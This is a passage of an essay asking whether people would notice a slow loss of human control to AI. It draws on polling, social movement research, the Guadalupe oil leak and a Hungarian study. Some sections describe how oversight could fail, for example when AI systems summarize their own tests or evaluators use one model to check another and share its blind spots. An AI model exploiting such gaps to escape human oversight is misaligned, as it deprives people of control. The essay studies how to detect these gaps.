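Quinnipiac asked about "future" systems, so its respondents were reporting a fear, and a fear of a dramatic takeover can fade if none comes. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will try to seize power within ten years, with each year equally likely. If eight years pass without an attempt, only a fifth of that 50% remains, and her estimate becomes

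0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) = 17%

Her fear has fallen by two-thirds without anyone deceiving her, and she has reasoned correctly about the danger she had in mind. But the past eight years would have seemed just as quiet to her if her city had been gradually losing control to AI.

Fear of nuclear war declined in a similar way. In June 1982, as many as a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. No later American protest on the subject came close to that size. People had good reasons to worry less, since the Cold War had ended and the United States and Russia had dismantled most of their weapons. But the world still had about 12,000 warheads in the early 2020s, and the public paid far less attention to the remaining danger.

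Alarm can have lasting effects if people turn it into law before it fades. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, and the government created the Environmental Protection Agency that December. The agency kept measuring pollution long after the demonstrations ended. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favored a similar step for AI, requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Standards written to prevent a catastrophe might not cover a city's bus planning, but they could lead to inspectors and public records that would help people notice other changes.

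### Whether using AI calms people down

People may also stop worrying about AI as they get used to it. When Haslberger and colleagues had British adults try generative AI, the participants came to view it more favorably. But American opinion as a whole has moved in the opposite direction. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), more Americans were using AI by March 2026, and more expected it to do harm.

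Using AI may still have a calming effect. Suppose 60% of people who don't use AI are worried about it, and using it lowers the figure to 40%. If 13% of the population started using it, as in NORC's figures, the share who were worried would fall by only 2.6 points (13% × 20 points). A few alarming news stories could cancel that out. These polls drew new samples each time. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after they began using AI.

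Differences between countries also count against the idea that familiarity removes worry. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of AI's future effects, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". These people are also comfortable by world standards, so comfort has not stopped them from worrying. But they continue to use AI despite their fears, and their use would make a society dependent on it.

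### Resignation

People can recognize a loss of control, resent it and still do nothing because they think it is inevitable. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper found this attitude toward online privacy when they surveyed 1,506 American adults by telephone in 2015. Of those surveyed, 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, but 65% had come to accept that they had little. The researchers counted the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned.

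If the two answers had been unrelated, about 55% would have agreed with both (0.84 × 0.65). Accepting that they had little control evidently hadn't made people want it less. In a later paper, Draper and Turow argued that companies encourage resignation, for example with privacy policies that hardly anyone can understand. Resigned people don't have a grievance because they expect no remedy.

Many Americans may be heading toward a similar view of AI. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes a public that is anxious about AI but sees its expansion as all but inevitable. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, little changed since 2023. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of adults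 have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. About 80% told AP-NORC that the government should make human control of AI a high priority. If both figures are accurate, at least 47% of adults (80 + 67 − 100) want the government to prioritize human control of AI but doubt that it can regulate AI.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and also trust their own governments most to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more skeptical. Worry about AI therefore tends to be greater where people trust their government less on regulation.

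People can doubt the government without giving up, however. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards, which few would do if they were sure that nothing could affect what AI companies do. Resigned people may also act when given an easy way to do so. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Estimates vary, but most users appear to have refused. They had put up with tracking for years without protesting, but could now stop much of it by tapping a button. Likewise, resigned residents of Ruth's city might never march on the council, but they might vote to take decisions back from its software if that choice were on the ballot.

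## Whether a few who notice can make others see

Resigned people know what they have lost, but people who never missed their influence would have to learn of the loss from someone else. The last premise of the argument is that nobody who notices the loss could make them see it. Someone usually does notice, and the lawyers and journalists who exposed Horizon understood the problem years before most of the public cared. Sociologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how something a few people know becomes a grievance that thousands share.

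### Grievances that organizers create

American sociologists once tended to assume that movements begin when grievances spread or grow stronger. McCarthy and Zald doubted this in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), partly because several studies had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they took part in collective action. Their resource mobilization theory starts from the money, labor and outside support that a movement can gather. They were willing to assume that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to give a movement ordinary supporters, if it is well organized and some established elite group backs it. For some purposes they went further and wrote that organizers may define, create and manipulate grievances.

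Their example is Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. The bill was already before Congress when the American Medical Association claimed that older people were not complaining about their medical care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, only then organized them to support the bill.

This shows that people who seem content may join a campaign once somebody asks them. But McCarthy and Zald accept that older people needed money for medical care, and a man who can't pay his hospital bill already knows he has a problem. Ruth has no such bill, so an organizer would have to create her grievance from almost nothing. The Medicare campaign doesn't show that anyone can do that.

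*The Trend of Social Movements in America* (McCarthy and Zald, 1973), an earlier and more cautious essay, is more helpful on comfort. Activism surged in the 1960s even though American incomes had risen since the Second World War, which suggests that comfort doesn't remove grievances. McCarthy and Zald point out that a rich society can support full-time activists with money from foundations, churches and even the government. Ruth's dividend would likewise allow some of her neighbors to spend their days studying the council. A comfortable society might therefore have more people looking for a loss of control, even if fewer felt it.

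### Grievances that arrive suddenly

In March 1979, a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Opponents of nuclear power had attracted few local people before the accident, but afterwards residents who had lived quietly beside the plant for years formed protest groups. The sociologist Edward Walsh, who studied the surrounding communities, called the accident a "suddenly imposed grievance" and argued in 1981 that resource mobilization theory had underestimated the importance of grievances.

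He did not think an accident was enough by itself. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), a study of citizen action on radioactive waste, cites his view that groups form more easily when an organized protest ideology already exists. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* similarly advises AI policy workers to influence media coverage before a visible AI accident, perhaps with realistic fiction. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened 12 days before the Three Mile Island accident.

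A slow loss of control would impose nothing suddenly, but accidents could still happen along the way. If the system in Ruth's city failed for a week, people would naturally demand a more reliable one, and a council that met this demand would depend on its software even more. People at Three Mile Island feared the same thing that had just gone wrong, whereas the failure in Ruth's city would annoy people for a different reason than the loss of control should.

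### Turning a loss into an injustice

In *Talking Politics*, Gamson (1992) examined how working people discussed four public issues, including nuclear power and affirmative action. He looked for three beliefs that support collective action. A sense of injustice is moral indignation, stronger than a cool judgment that something is unfair, and it requires "motivated human actors" who bear some of the blame. Agency is the belief that people like oneself can change the situation by acting together. Identity is a sense of "we", usually in opposition to a "they". Gamson thought that without an opponent, the target of a protest is likely to remain an abstraction, such as hunger or disease.

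A neighbor could tell Ruth that human influence over the city had declined, but that is abstract. She might react more strongly if he told her that the mayor had signed a contract that stopped the council from seeing how the software weighed her letter. *What Strikes the Responsive Chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) found that protesters agreed more with messages that blamed a specific person or organization than with those that blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. These people were already protesting, so the result doesn't show that naming a culprit would persuade someone who had stayed at home. An honest campaigner would also have no specific culprit to name if no particular person or organization had caused the loss.

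People in Gamson's study drew on their own experience to interpret the news in their own ways. But an interpretation missing from the mass media rarely came up in their conversations, however often activists used it. Ruth's briefing could keep an interpretation out of conversation in the same way, just by omitting the subject. Gamson also noted that people sometimes take part first and develop their political views later. Someone who went to a meeting about the bus route to keep a friend company might come home with a grievance about the council.

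### The oil under the dunes

At the Guadalupe oil field on the central California coast, Unocal thinned heavy crude oil with diluent, a clear liquid similar to kerosene. For 38 years, corroded pipes leaked diluent into the sand, where it settled on top of the groundwater, mostly out of sight. *Environmental Hazard and Institutional Betrayal* (Beamish, 2001) puts the total at up to 20 million gallons. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Guadalupe Oil Field* estimates 12 million gallons from at least 80 plumes. At the lower figure, the average plume grew by at most 11 gallons a day.

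People at the oil field knew about the leaks. *Accumulating trouble* (Beamish, 2000) describes a "culture of silence" in which workers kept the spill secret once they saw that it threatened their operation's future. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that state investigators had evidence of attempts to cover up leaks since 1978. A whistleblower told the authorities in February 1990.

So long a silence is surprising if each worker decided alone whether to speak. Suppose 50 people knew, and each had a 2% chance of reporting the leak in any year. The chance that at least one of them would do so within a year is

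1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

and within five years it is over 99%. At Guadalupe, about twelve years passed between the earliest evidence of a cover-up and the whistleblower's report. The invented numbers may be too generous, but workers who depend on one another for their jobs also don't decide independently. A secret can therefore last even when many people know it.

Residents had noticed something too, and had long complained that an oily fluid was contaminating beaches and harming seals and sea lions, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). One resident told Beamish that if half of a liquid disappears between one tank and the next, there must be a hole in the pipe. But residents could not measure how much went into the pipes and how much came out.

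Even after the whistleblower's report, most people paid little attention for several years. Of the 162 stories about the leak that the main local newspaper had run by mid-1997, only 28 appeared from 1989 to 1993. In 1992, a burst Unocal pipe nearby spilled 6,000 gallons of black crude onto a popular beach and killed dozens of birds. That spill made headlines immediately, although the state estimated that the leak under the dunes was 2,000 times as large.

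The smaller spill helped people see the larger one. Local newspapers began to list Unocal's accidents together, and one weekly connected eight of them. When the size of the Guadalupe leak became clear in 1993 and 1994, residents saw it as the worst item in a long record. In 1994 Unocal pleaded no contest to three criminal charges and had to pay $1.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Unocal to Pay $1.5 Million for Petroleum Leak* (1994).

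Few people said that the leak had seriously harmed their health. They were angry because the company had denied the leak and because they thought state agencies had failed to act. This is good evidence against the premise that the few who notice can't make others see, since people who had felt no injury for decades formed a grievance when they learned what others had known. Ruth might also resent being deceived about who ran her city, even if she didn't miss her influence. But Unocal had covered up the leak, and Ruth would have no cover-up to discover if her council had published every contract and announced every change.

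San Luis Obispo County residents were also unusually alert, because they had already fought a nuclear plant and offshore drilling. Beamish found some of his 39 interviewees through referrals, and nine of the 16 who had no official role in the matter were environmental activists. The same news might have caused less anger in a county where people trusted the oil industry.

### Who would notice first

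AI company employees would be well placed to notice a loss of control early. They could see how often customers accept a system's recommendations unchanged and which tasks customers no longer do themselves. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

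Coxon reached a large audience quickly, while the Guadalupe whistleblower's report attracted little notice for years. But extinction is easier to explain than a gradual loss of influence. An employee who resigned because hundreds of councils had stopped overruling their software would have a much duller story and no striking images, such as photographs of dead birds, to illustrate it.

Resigning also has a downside for everyone else. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to resign. People who give up a well-paid job are easier to believe, but they can no longer see what happens inside the company. Those who stay may gradually see less as well. If AI systems wrote the company's code, ran its tests and summarized the results, employees would get most of their information about those systems from the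 systems themselves.

Outside evaluators have less reason to protect a company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The right to publish matters a great deal because the public would learn little from evaluators who, like bank examiners, had to keep most of their findings confidential.

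These evaluators could find out whether a company's staff still understand its AI systems and can overrule them, and METR could compare two companies. They would learn much less about a city that had bought the software. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labor to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, so the evaluators might also need AI to do their work. An evaluator who used one model to read another's records could miss whatever both models tended to overlook.

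City officials could see a loss that company staff and evaluators could not. A planner who can't answer a councillor's question without consulting the system knows exactly what the city has lost. Like the oil workers, though, she has a reason to keep quiet, because admitting that she depends on the system would suggest that the city no longer needs her. Her replacement, trained on the system from the start, may never notice the loss.

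A journalist could ask fifty councils when they last overruled their software, and find a pattern that no single official could see. But if she relied on AI to search and summarize their records, she might find only what the software ranked as important. And readers like Ruth would see her article only if their AI assistants included it in the morning briefing.

### Teaching people to recognize slow change

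If the planner or the journalist goes public, she might begin by explaining how a society can lose control in small steps. An experiment in Hungary, where democratic institutions had been eroding for more than a decade, suggests that such an explanation may have little effect.

In *Cracks in the System*, Orosz, Salamon and colleagues randomly divided 1,175 Hungarian adults into three groups. One group read testimonies and expert comments about how authoritarian systems build up gradually, for example through censorship and the appointment of loyalists. Another read about signs that these systems are weakening, such as insiders changing sides, contradictory official messages and public ridicule. A control group read about healthy competition. Everyone then explained the main idea as if to a younger person. The exercise took less than 15 minutes.

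Participants then judged five statements in the style of an authoritarian leader, including "Independent courts must not stand in the way of the nation's interests." They also rated possible signs of a weakening regime and gave their views on a real Hungarian bill to restrict foreign-funded media and civil society groups. The table shows each lesson's effect relative to the control group, in standard deviations.

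| Outcome | Lesson on gradual erosion | Lesson on signs of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with authoritarian statements | −0.10 | −0.29 |
| Perception that the statements were authoritarian | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Concern about authoritarianism | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Moral outrage | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Perceived threat to democracy | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Recognition of signs of weakness | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Negative feelings toward the government over the bill | 0.18 | 0.27 |
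| Agreement with the bill | −0.03 | −0.13 |

The researchers preregistered a prediction that the lesson on gradual erosion would do more than the lesson on weakness to make people sensitive to authoritarian statements, but it did less. It had statistically significant effects only on outrage and on feelings toward the government, and the effect on outrage was barely significant. The lesson on weakness had significant effects on everything in the table except agreement with the bill, which neither lesson detectably changed. Government and opposition supporters mostly responded alike.

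Orosz and colleagues explain the difference partly with a theory of learning from 1972, the Rescorla–Wagner model. In simplified form,

change in belief = learning rate × (what happened − what the person expected)

Each step of a gradual change is close to what people expect, so they learn little from it. They learn more when an insider suddenly breaks with the government, because that surprises them. But the researchers didn't measure surprise, so this explanation is a guess. They also suggest that Hungarians had already heard a lot about democratic erosion. If so, a lesson about losing influence to AI might work better, because fewer people would have heard it before.

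The researchers measured everything immediately after the lesson, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted. If the result carries over to AI, campaigners may do better to talk about a safety chief who resigned, or a town that took back control of its buses from software, than to describe how cities in general lose control. The town's example would also show people that they could do something about the problem.

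### Signs that could make a slow loss plain

Campaigners would also need evidence about their own city. The measures of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues propose could supply some of it. But people can easily overlook a figure that rises slowly each year, for the same reason that participants in Liu and colleagues' study saw less change in records of winter temperatures than in records of whether a lake had frozen.

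Laws on AI incidents are unlikely to help. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's definition includes loss of control of a model, but only if it causes death or injury. Nobody has died or been injured in Ruth's city, and its system does what the council bought it to do, so there would be no incident to report.

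A city could instead choose a yes-or-no marker in advance. For example, it could make a week of running the buses without the system a yearly test, and declare that a failure would mean it had lost control of them. Choosing the marker beforehand protects it from the suspicion that somebody picked the worst figure afterwards. Suppose a campaigner looks through 20 indicators, and each has a 5% chance of looking alarming even when people are still in control. If the indicators are independent, the chance that at least one looks alarming is

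1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Sam, Ruth's skeptical neighbor, thinks there is a 20% chance that people have lost control. If every city that had lost control had at least one alarming indicator, the campaigner's discovery of one should raise his estimate only to 28%. If the city instead chose a single marker in advance, with a 5% chance of being tripped if people were in control and an 80% chance if they were not, his estimate should rise to 80% when the city trips it.

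Officials might try to avoid triggering a marker while keeping no real control. If the marker were two years without overruling the system, the council could reject one trivial recommendation a year. A test of running the buses is harder to fake, especially if an outsider picks the week, but it costs money and makes passengers late.

A marker could also slow the drift in what people consider normal, because residents would have a written statement of what an earlier public thought was serious. A later council could abolish the test, but it would have to hold a vote, which would give journalists a definite event to report.
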